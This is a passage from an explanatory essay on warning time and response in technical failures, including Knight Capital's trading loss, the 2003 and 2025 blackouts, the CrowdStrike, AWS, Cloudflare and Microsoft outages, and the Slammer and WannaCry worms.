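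Allspaw rightly takes this as a warning about hindsight. It is also a good reason to decide in advance when to shut a system down, because engineers who expect blame for stopping will be tempted to spend a few more minutes looking for the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed to give its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The limit that needed no warning

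By then the SEC required a control that did not depend on anyone's judgement during the emergency. It adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject any order that would take its total exposure, or a customer's, past a preset limit. The controls must also catch orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates.

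These checks have to be automatic and happen before an order reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates why with a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Less than two years later, Knight's software averaged about 1,500 trades a second. For the same reason, the SEC required brokers to count orders towards the limit as they send them, and rejected a suggestion to count only completed trades. Brokers may discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade. The SEC also mentioned "early warning" mechanisms for when a limit is near, but left them optional.

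The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may use tools supplied by an exchange or another company, but must be able to monitor them directly, and only the broker may adjust them. The broker therefore cannot simply trust a customer's promise to stay within a limit.

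Knight had a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control, but it had not put one on SMARS.

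The table gives rough estimates of how much a working limit would have saved Knight. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales, and it lost about 7 percent of that. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes and that the percentage loss would have been the same at any size. The $2 million limit is the 33 Account's actual limit, and the others are hypothetical.

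| Limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |

The positions actually grew more slowly at first, so each limit would have taken longer to trip, but the losses would be about the same. Even the loosest limit would have prevented 85 percent of the damage. None of them would have required anyone to read an email or know what Power Peg was, because the limits depend only on the size of the position. Some harm would still have occurred before a limit tripped, but Knight would have chosen its approximate size in advance.

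The designer of a limit still has to choose the right quantity to measure. Knight's net exposure that morning, its purchases minus its short sales, was only $350 million, about a nineteenth of the two combined. A limit on net exposure might have tripped very late or not at all.

Allspaw objects that people judge whether a control is "appropriate" or "reasonably designed" by the outcome, and call it reasonable until there is an accident. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly generated prices from leftover test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC faulted Knight for fixing only the immediate problem. Allspaw's objection also weakens the SEC's use of this incident, because its relevance is easier to see now than it was then. The system and the mistake involved were different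 from those in August 2012, so the incident was not strictly a precursor.

The objection doesn't excuse Knight's lack of an exposure limit, because the SEC had published the requirement and its reasons well before the accident. The right level for a limit is debatable, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop orders at any level. It paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

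Brokers still fall short of the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms' common failings, such as setting limits at unreasonable levels and exempting certain types of order from the checks. It also describes "soft" blocks, which hold an order until an employee reviews it and decides whether to release it. Soft blocks again depend on how quickly a person responds, but the delay is far safer than at Knight because the order cannot trade during the review. Employees who release nearly every order may stop looking closely, so FINRA recommends that a supervisor separately review their reasons.

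## The North American blackout of August 2003

Unlike Knight's staff, who did not read the warnings they received, operators at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy received none. Their alarm software had stopped working on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, and nothing on their screens showed the failure. Less than two hours later, a local fault grew into a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

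Most of the evidence comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). All times are p.m. Eastern Time.

Electricity can take many paths through a power grid from generators to customers, so when one line drops out, its load shifts to the others at once. The extra current heats them, and they expand and sag. If a line sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and flows into the ground. A relay, a device that detects such faults, then disconnects, or "trips", the line. Operators therefore have to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or generator. In 2003, they had thirty minutes after a loss to get back to that state.

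### How the alarms failed silently

FirstEnergy's control system, made by General Electric, sounded an alarm when a line switched off or a voltage went outside its limits. The last valid alarm came at 2:14.

The alarm program failed because of a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two processes. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes wrote to the same data at once and corrupted it, which sent the program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug and had to slow the program down with added delays to reproduce the crash. A General Electric manager doubted that more testing would have caught it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed makers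 of critical systems for ignoring research on how to build robust software.

FirstEnergy could have protected itself without finding the bug. The Task Force pointed out that engineers can set up a control system to raise an alarm when its alarm function fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such check. To its operators, a failed alarm system therefore looked the same as an afternoon with no alarms. The rest of the control system went on collecting mostly accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have checked those measurements by hand, screen by screen, if they had known they needed to.

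The company's computer staff knew more than the operators did. Unprocessed alarms piled up behind the stalled program, and from 2:20 some remote terminals stopped working. The main server failed at 2:41. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the computer staff. By 3:08 they had restarted the main server, and a diagnostic check showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They had not told the operators about the server failures and did not ask whether alarms were coming in again.

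FirstEnergy said its computer staff did not know the alarms were down until an operator told them at 3:42. The pages had gone to people who could repair a server but were not watching the grid. Unlike Knight's emails, the pages were read and acted on within minutes, but the staff treated them as a computer problem.

Telling the operators that the alarms had failed might not have been enough. One FirstEnergy employee with experience as an operator told investigators that alarms often failed and that this failure did not surprise him. There were also clues in the control room, where pens on the paper charts drew flat lines and screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. Investigators found no sign that any operator reported the flat lines.

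### The telephone calls from outside

At 2:27 the Star–South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and switched itself back on. FirstEnergy shared the line with a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP), whose equipment recorded the trip. AEP telephoned at 2:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. They discussed the call at 2:51 and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 3:19, after equipment at the site had confirmed the trip, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem.

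The call at 2:32 gave FirstEnergy's operators the warning that their alarms had failed to give. A line can trip briefly without anything serious being wrong, but neighbouring AEP had recorded a trip on a shared line and FirstEnergy's alarms had not, so either AEP's equipment or FirstEnergy's alarms were wrong. The operators might have found out which by asking their computer staff, who were dealing with failed servers by 2:54. AEP also doubted the reading, and at 3:20 its staff decided to treat it as a "fluke".

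The later calls were more alarming and harder to interpret. At about 3:35, the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and other callers reported disturbances. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect a fault on somebody else's system. At 3:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line flash over to a tree. The crew named the wrong line, and the operator could see power flowing on that one, so the report added to the confusion. A minute later Perry's operator called for the third time to say, "We ain't going to be here much longer". At 3:56 another grid organisation warned of a dangerous overload on a FirstEnergy line, but a FirstEnergy operator still concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

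The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across the region, should also have been able to see the danger. It had software that simulated the loss of each important line in turn. That day an analyst turned off the software's automatic schedule to fix a data error, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 2:40, but then a second data error kept the software from working. It was fully back in service at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

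### From two hours to two seconds

Three of FirstEnergy's main lines tripped between 3:05 and 3:42 because the company had let trees grow too tall beneath them. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, the most it could safely carry for a short time. The power then shifted to smaller lines, which overloaded and began to fail. The cascade started when Sammis–Star, another main line, tripped at 4:05:57.

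| Time | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | Last valid alarm | 1 h 52 min |
| 2:32 | First call from AEP | 1 h 34 min |
| 3:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin trips at 44% of its emergency rating | 60 min |
| 3:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper trips at 88% | 34 min |
| 3:41:35 | Star–South Canton trips for good at 93% | 24 min |
| 3:45 | Shift supervisor tells his manager they seem to be losing the system | 21 min |
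| 4:05:55 | Dale–West Canton, an overloaded smaller line, trips | 2 seconds |
| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star trips | None |

AEP's call is a better choice for the first signal than the low voltages that operators noticed earlier. At 1:13 one operator started telephoning power plants for help because voltages were sagging "all over" the system. But staff described the day as fairly typical for August, and simulations showed that the grid could still have survived any single loss until the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 3:05.

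The start of harm is also debatable, because some customers around Akron lost power before 4:05. 4:05:57 is the natural starting point for the wider blackout, since the Task Force concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade after that.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | FirstEnergy starts using the control system, 1995 | First call from AEP, 2:32 | Up to 8 years |
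| Available warning | First call from AEP, 2:32 | Cascade starts, 4:06 | 94 min |
| Recognised warning | Supervisor sees the danger, 3:45 | Cascade starts, 4:06 | 21 min |
| Response time | Supervisor sees the danger, 3:45 | Cascade ends, 4:13 | 28 min |

The detection lag was close to zero because a blackout is immediately obvious. The margin is −7 minutes, but the response time used to calculate it is only nominal, because no one contained the cascade. The cascade ended when the Northeast had split from the rest of the grid and the fragments had either balanced supply with demand or lost power.

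There was some recognised warning here, unlike in the flash crash or at Knight, but it did not help. The only effective remedy would have been to cut off some customers deliberately to save the rest. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load, around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have averted the blackout. Elsewhere in its report, the Task Force was less confident, warning that by 3:46 even a large cut might have come too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme that would have shed load in these conditions and few switches it could operate remotely, so it would have had to send people out to do much of the work, and twenty-one minutes was probably too short for that.

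An hour might have been enough time to act, and operators would have needed to cut off less power early on. But at 3:05 no line was carrying more than its normal rating. An operator would have had to black out customers because a simulation showed that the next failure would be dangerous. This is an even harder version of what Allspaw calls a sacrifice decision, because the loss to be avoided had not yet started.

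After 4:05:57 the grid held for three minutes. Another main line tripped at 4:08:59, and one more followed seven seconds later. Starting at 4:10:36.2, six main lines tripped in 2.4 seconds. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down.

Some of this speed came from the protective equipment. Many relays had a backup setting, called zone 3, meant to detect short circuits far along the grid. A severe overload produces the same high current and low voltage as such a short circuit, so the relays could not tell them apart. Sammis–Star and thirteen other important lines tripped this way without a short circuit. The Task Force thought that, without these trips, each overloaded line might have held for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. It suggested that even fifteen extra minutes might have let people recognise the problem and act. The relays worked as designed to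 protect individual lines, but they took away the time needed to save the grid. The share-trading halts of August 2015 caused a similar problem.

### Critical slowing down

Better use of existing tools would have given an hour's warning. FirstEnergy, like MISO, had software for simulating the loss of each line. FirstEnergy's was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. Such software needs an accurate model of the grid, though, and a single line wrongly marked as working had disabled MISO's software.

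Some researchers have looked for a warning that needs no model. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a nudged marble takes longer to roll back in a shallow bowl than in a deep one, and on a flat surface it does not return at all. In a grid, the disturbances are constant small changes in supply and demand. If each one takes longer to fade, each reading resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises. The disturbances also add up to wider swings, so variance rises.

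A standard example, in slightly simplified notation, is

du/dt = s − u²

Here u is a quantity that changes quickly, such as a voltage, and s is the distance to the tipping point. The system rests at u = √s. If something pushes it a small distance x away, x shrinks at the rate 2√s, which falls to zero as s does. With steady random nudges, the variance is proportional to 1/√s. Some invented distances show the effect, with time in seconds:

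| Distance s | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation of readings one second apart | Variance (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 s | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 s | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 s | 0.82 | 10 |

Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, looked for this pattern in power grids. They removed slow trends from the readings, then calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving two-minute window. They used 100 simulated collapses of a three-generator grid to fit a formula that estimates the time left before a blackout. Its estimates were good in 20 further simulations, especially close to the collapse.

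They then tried the formula on a real blackout, the cascade of 10 August 1996, which split the grid of western North America into five parts and cut off 7.5 million customers. The surviving data were about ten minutes of printed frequency charts, which the researchers scanned and converted into numbers. Both autocorrelation and variance rose in each of the last four minutes before the blackout, and they report that the formula would have predicted it three minutes ahead.

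Three minutes of warning is useful to an automatic load-shedding scheme but not to people who have to telephone one another. It is also uncertain whether the warning was real. Like the supercomputer test of VPIN, this test used a known disaster, so it gives no false alarm ratio. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues accept that operators would first have to observe both measures under normal conditions. Their formula also came from a small simulated grid on which demand grew by 21 to 27 percent per minute, far faster than it grows on a summer afternoon in Oregon. Successive two-minute windows also share most of their data, so a chance rise in one carries over into the next and makes the trends look more significant than they are.

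Later work by some of the same researchers was more cautious. In *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions* (2014), Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues described the patterns as strong enough only "in some cases". *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) uses a model of the network to decide how to combine readings from different places. That may well improve the signal, but the original attraction of the approach was that it needed no model.

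Monitoring for critical slowing down would probably not have helped much in 2003. The data were available, since frequency charts were among the few instruments in FirstEnergy's control room that kept working. But critical slowing down shows a gradual approach to instability, and the trouble in Ohio began with lines hitting trees while the grid was still stable. The Task Force searched the frequency records for unusual patterns before the cascade and found none. However, it was looking for regular oscillations, not rising autocorrelation, so it could have missed a signal that emerged in the last hour as each lost line weakened the grid, and checking for one would take a separate test.

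### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In Spain in 2025, operators did notice early signs of trouble and acted on them, but all of mainland Spain and Portugal still lost power at 12:33 p.m. local time. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report in March 2026. The summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists many interacting factors as causes, including weak voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

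The Iberian blackout involved too much voltage, whereas Ohio had too little. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each generator had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage up at neighbouring plants. ENTSO-E says no earlier blackout on the continental European grid had involved such a cascade, so operators had no precursor there to learn from.

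It was also very fast. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) describes the grid as secure at 12:32:00 and out of step with the rest of Europe 79 seconds later, at 12:33:19. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first lost line and the cascade.

*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that large oscillations ran through the European grid from 12:03 to 12:07 and again from 12:19 to 12:21. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and switched in 11 extra lines. This was a sensible response that helped to calm the oscillations, but, as at Knight, it aggravated another problem, in this case the excess voltage. Counting from 12:03, the operators had half an hour's recognised warning of oscillations, but only about a minute's available warning of the voltage cascade.

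The two problems also differed in how widely they could be observed. Instruments across Europe recorded the oscillations, but *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the voltage trouble stayed largely within the Iberian Peninsula and that frequency disturbances spread only later. Frequency readings from a distant part of the grid would therefore have given little warning of the voltage rise, however well they were analysed.

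## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the cloud outages of 2025

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to its customers' Windows computers. The file crashed about 8.5 million of them, according to The Stack. As with the voltage cascade in Spain, there was almost no warning. But unlike grid operators, who cannot control how fast a fault spreads, CrowdStrike could have sent the file out gradually instead of to everyone at once.

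### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, uses a program called the sensor to monitor each computer for signs of attack. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out "Rapid Response Content", files of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 crash to a mismatch between the sensor and this content.

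Version 7.11 of the sensor, released on 28 February 2024, added a check on the messages that programs on the same computer send each other. The check's definition let a pattern set conditions on 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Wildcards hid the mistake because a wildcard matches anything, so a pattern with one in field 21 never made the sensor look up the missing value. Every pattern in CrowdStrike's tests had a wildcard there, as did the patterns it sent to customers on 5 March and three more times in April. On 19 July it sent two new patterns, one of which had a condition other than a wildcard in field 21. CrowdStrike's validation program was also built for 21 values, so it let the pattern through. When the sensor tried to read the twenty-first value, it accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows.

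CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successful updates among the company's reasons for trusting this one. None of those four updates had used field 21, so their success was no evidence about it. A simple check when building the sensor, comparing the number of fields with the number of values, would have found the fault, and CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the crash.

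### Why a fast withdrawal was not enough

The flaw was present for 142 days before it caused harm, but there was no warning because the first observable signal was the first crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, about 78 minutes after the crashes began.

CrowdStrike noticed, identified and withdrew the bad file in 78 minutes, which is a respectable time, but the withdrawal helped only machines that had not yet received the file, such as those that were switched off. A crashed machine had to restart and connect to the internet to get the correction. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again before they could connect. Somebody had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

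Even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file after ten minutes, more than a million machines would still have needed repair, assuming they crashed at an even rate of about 109,000 a minute.

### Staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to some early adopters, then to everyone else. In a staged release, the first failures happen on a small share of machines and serve as a warning for the rest. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the content files, which CrowdStrike had designed for speed. It has since started to send each new pattern to larger and larger "rings" of machines, observing the results after each one.

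The table shows a hypothetical schedule for 8.5 million machines. It assumes that the file crashes every machine on arrival and that the company withdraws it 78 minutes after the first crash, as CrowdStrike did. The margin for each stage is the time between the withdrawal and when that stage would have received the file.

| Stage | Machines added | Start | Observation time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
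| 1 | 8,500 | 0:00 | 1 h | −78 min |
| 2 | 76,500 | 1:00 | 3 h | −18 min |
| 3 | 765,000 | 4:00 | 8 h | +2 h 42 min |
| 4 | 7,650,000 | 12:00 | None | +10 h 42 min |

The 85,000 machines in the first two stages crash. The other 8,415,000, or 99 percent of the total, never receive the file. CrowdStrike responds no faster than it actually did, but most machines are not scheduled to receive the file until after the response is over.

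The schedule's first stage is too short. It lasts an hour, but the company needs 78 minutes to withdraw the update, so the second stage starts before staff have finished. With a first stage of ninety minutes, only 8,500 machines would have crashed. A circuit breaker that held back the next stage whenever too many machines stopped reporting would have the same effect without the extra wait.

Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a fault crashes a share p of machines, the chance that a stage of n machines includes at least one crash is

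1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, the first stage of 8,500 machines has only a 57 percent chance of producing at least one crash, and engineers could easily attribute a single crash to something else. By the end of the second stage, they would expect eight or nine crashes. But such a fault would crash only 850 machines even if it reached every machine. A fault that takes more than twelve hours to cause a crash would be worse, because it would pass through every stage undetected.

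Staging also has a considerable drawback for security software, because customers in the last stage would wait twelve hours for protection against an attack that may already be under way. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide when to take content updates, and cautious customers will want to take them late. But some customers have to take each update first, because if they all wait a day, they all receive it together and nobody is warned of a fault.

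### Finding the cause at AWS and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike found the faulty file quickly. In two large outages in late 2025, engineers noticed the problem almost immediately but took much longer to find its cause.

The first outage was at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns a name into a numerical address. One AWS program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply the plans. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force.

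On the night of 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind. By the time it wrote its plan, its check was out of date, and it replaced a new plan with a much older one. A second Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the older plan. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's domain name stopped pointing to any address. The failure came from a race condition, like the one that froze FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. The delayed Enactor was arguably an early signal, but such delays had been harmless until then, and nobody could have been expected to predict an outage from one.

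AWS engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that his team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly at the cause but "got lost in the noise", much as useful readings did at Three Mile Island. Howard warned against the usual response of adding another alarm after each incident. Many of the repair tools needed a working Enactor, which caused further delay.

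The outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, took longer to diagnose. According to the post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The change caused duplicate entries in a file used for telling human visitors from automated ones. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network. The software that read the file allowed for 200 entries, against about 60 in normal use, and crashed when it received more. Websites began to show errors at 11:28. (The opening of the post-mortem gives 11:20, but ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors the internet from outside, saw the failures start at about 11:30.)

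An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, but engineers first suspected the wrong causes. The earliest symptom was slow responses from a storage service, so they tried to fix that. Some also suspected an attack. This was a reasonable guess because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on equipment outside its network, happened to go down at the same time. There had also been a recent run of very large attacks. The engineers were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37.

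The network kept recovering because Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, and each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The company did not release the files gradually, so the gradual database change confused engineers without sparing any customers.

| Interval | AWS | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins to first alarm | Almost none | 3 min |
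| First alarm to correct diagnosis | 50 min | 126 min |
| Correct diagnosis to main repair | 107 min | 53 min |
| Main repair to full recovery | 11 h 55 min | 2 h 36 min |

Diagnosis took 70 percent of the time between Cloudflare's first alarm and the main repair. A perfect alarm would have saved three minutes. But some remedies did not need a diagnosis. Cloudflare's engineers reduced the errors at 13:05 by routing two services around the failing software, half an hour before they understood the cause. Disconnecting from the market would also have worked at Knight without a diagnosis. Cloudflare has since promised more "kill switches" for turning off individual features across its network.

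### The second failure at AWS

Diagnosis took up a much smaller share of the AWS outage, most of which came after engineers repaired the original fault at 2:25 a.m. While the database was down, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. Once the database was back, the software tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting new work and restarting the management software at 4:14 a.m. They cleared the problem by 5:28.

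That left a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines started up without working connections. Automatic health checks then failed for working equipment, and AWS's systems took it out of service. Customers began to see connection errors at 5:30 a.m., but monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52, 82 minutes later, even though the whole company was already paying attention to the outage. Engineers solved the problem at 9:36 by turning off the automatic removals. Like the protective relays in the 2003 blackout, the health checks had been removing capacity when the system needed it.

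AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity these checks can remove at once. Like a staged release, such a limit gives people time to respond. A similar limit might have helped Cloudflare in February 2026, when a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to delete everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers reversed the change.

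### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Staged release did not expose the fault behind Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026, which cut millions of people off from their email and messages for about 24 hours. Microsoft had updated its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as Outlook, in July. The company said in its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), that it had extended the update worldwide over several weeks and seen no problems. The update then ran for more than three months "without impact".

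The update contained a fault that appeared only under heavy load, when processes on a server queued for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. According to Microsoft's final report (2026), this happened when some servers were out of service for maintenance, traffic from the messaging program Teams had moved to these gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. (The preliminary report had attributed the missing servers to an unrelated issue.) The staged release had varied which servers ran the update, but during those weeks they never met all three conditions at once. Knight's gradual installation in 2012 had revealed no problem for much the same reason.

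A load test could have deliberately created the conditions that trigger the fault. Microsoft did run load tests, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault is worse on machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

The early server failures gave some warning. Teams moved to the gateways about 15 hours before the wider outage, and isolated servers in some regions began to fail during that period. Information Age did not report when these servers failed, so the warning could have come anywhere from minutes to most of a day before the wider outage. It would also have been easy to dismiss, because a network of this size presumably loses a few servers on most days.

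Engineers received a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC. They saw unusually heavy load on the servers and took about three hours to establish that user traffic had not increased. Servers were failing, and each failed server's traffic shifted to the remaining ones, which made them more likely to fail too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers had stopped responding. When engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again.

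The age of the fault slowed Microsoft's repair. Its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made in July, so its engineers had to write a new update during the outage. By contrast, Cloudflare recovered by restoring an earlier version of one file, and CrowdStrike withdrew a file it had sent that morning.

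## Computer worms from Slammer to WannaCry, and the shrinking time to patch

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It gets in through a flaw in other software, and the maker of that software has often released a repair, called a patch, before the worm appears. Worms do most of their damage on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Defenders may have weeks or months between the patch and the attack, and then only seconds or hours while the worm spreads.

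### Slammer's ten minutes

Just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began infecting computers running Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and think the true number was higher.

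Slammer had no instructions to steal or destroy anything, so the harm came from the traffic it produced. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

In July 2001, the number of machines infected by an earlier worm, Code Red, had doubled about every 37 minutes. Both worms spread by trying internet addresses at random, but Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second.

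That figure roughly accounts for the doubling time. There were about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one random try in 57,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. At 4,000 tries a second, each infected machine would infect another about every 14 seconds. Because the newly infected machines would also spread the worm, the total would double in about ten seconds.

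Growth slows as more of the tries hit machines that already have the worm. The logistic equation describes this:

di/dt = r × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and r is the initial growth rate. For a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, r is ln 2 ÷ 8.5, or about 0.082 per second. If an alarm sounds when the worm has infected a share a of the machines, the time left until it has infected half of them is

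T = ln((1 − a) ÷ a) ÷ r

An alarm at 1 percent therefore leaves about 56 seconds (ln 99 ÷ 0.082). The table gives the times for other alarm levels and for a worm that spreads at Code Red's speed.

| Share infected when the alarm sounds | Time until half are infected, Slammer | Same, at Code Red's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 s | 1 h 57 min |
| 1% | 56 s | 4 h 5 min |
| 0.1% | 85 s | 6 h 9 min |
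| 0.01% | 113 s | 8 h 12 min |

Making the alarm ten times as sensitive adds only 28 seconds of warning against Slammer. At the bottom of the table, the alarm has to detect a worm from seven or eight infected machines worldwide, and an alarm that sensitive would presumably raise many false alarms.

People responded quickly, and many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This was unusually easy because Slammer used a channel that carried almost nothing else of importance. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. But even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could, so they relieved the congestion but protected almost nobody from infection. If a worm spreading at Code Red's speed had set off an alarm at 1 percent infected,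 the same one-hour response would have come when it had infected about 3 percent.

Slammer's own traffic did more than the filters to slow it down. In the logistic model, a worm that starts from one machine infects 90 percent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Slammer followed the model closely at first, then fell behind because its copies had filled the available network links and were competing for bandwidth. After three minutes, total scanning levelled off at about 55 million scans a second. That is about 730 a second for each of 75,000 machines, less than a fifth of the early rate per machine. Some networks also failed under the load, which cut off the infected machines inside them.

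Better patching would also have slowed the worm, since the growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. If the owners of 90 percent of those machines had installed the patch, the doubling time would have been 85 seconds and the alarm at 1 percent would have left about nine minutes, still far less than the hour people needed. Stretching the 56 seconds to an hour would have required more than 98 percent of them to install it. Patching protects the patched machines but gives the remaining owners little extra time to react. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast.

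### WannaCry and the National Health Service

In 2017 two attacks used the same flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already patched the flaw when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit (a working method of attack) that the US National Security Agency had developed.

| Event | Date | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the patch | 14 March 2017 | 0 |
| Shadow Brokers publish the exploit | 14 April | 31 |
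| WannaCry | 12 May | 59 |
| NotPetya | 27 June | 105 |

WannaCry struck 28 days after the leak. It was ransomware, meaning it encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment to unlock them. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined its effect on England's National Health Service (NHS). *Investigation* (2017) reports that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of some of their devices. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

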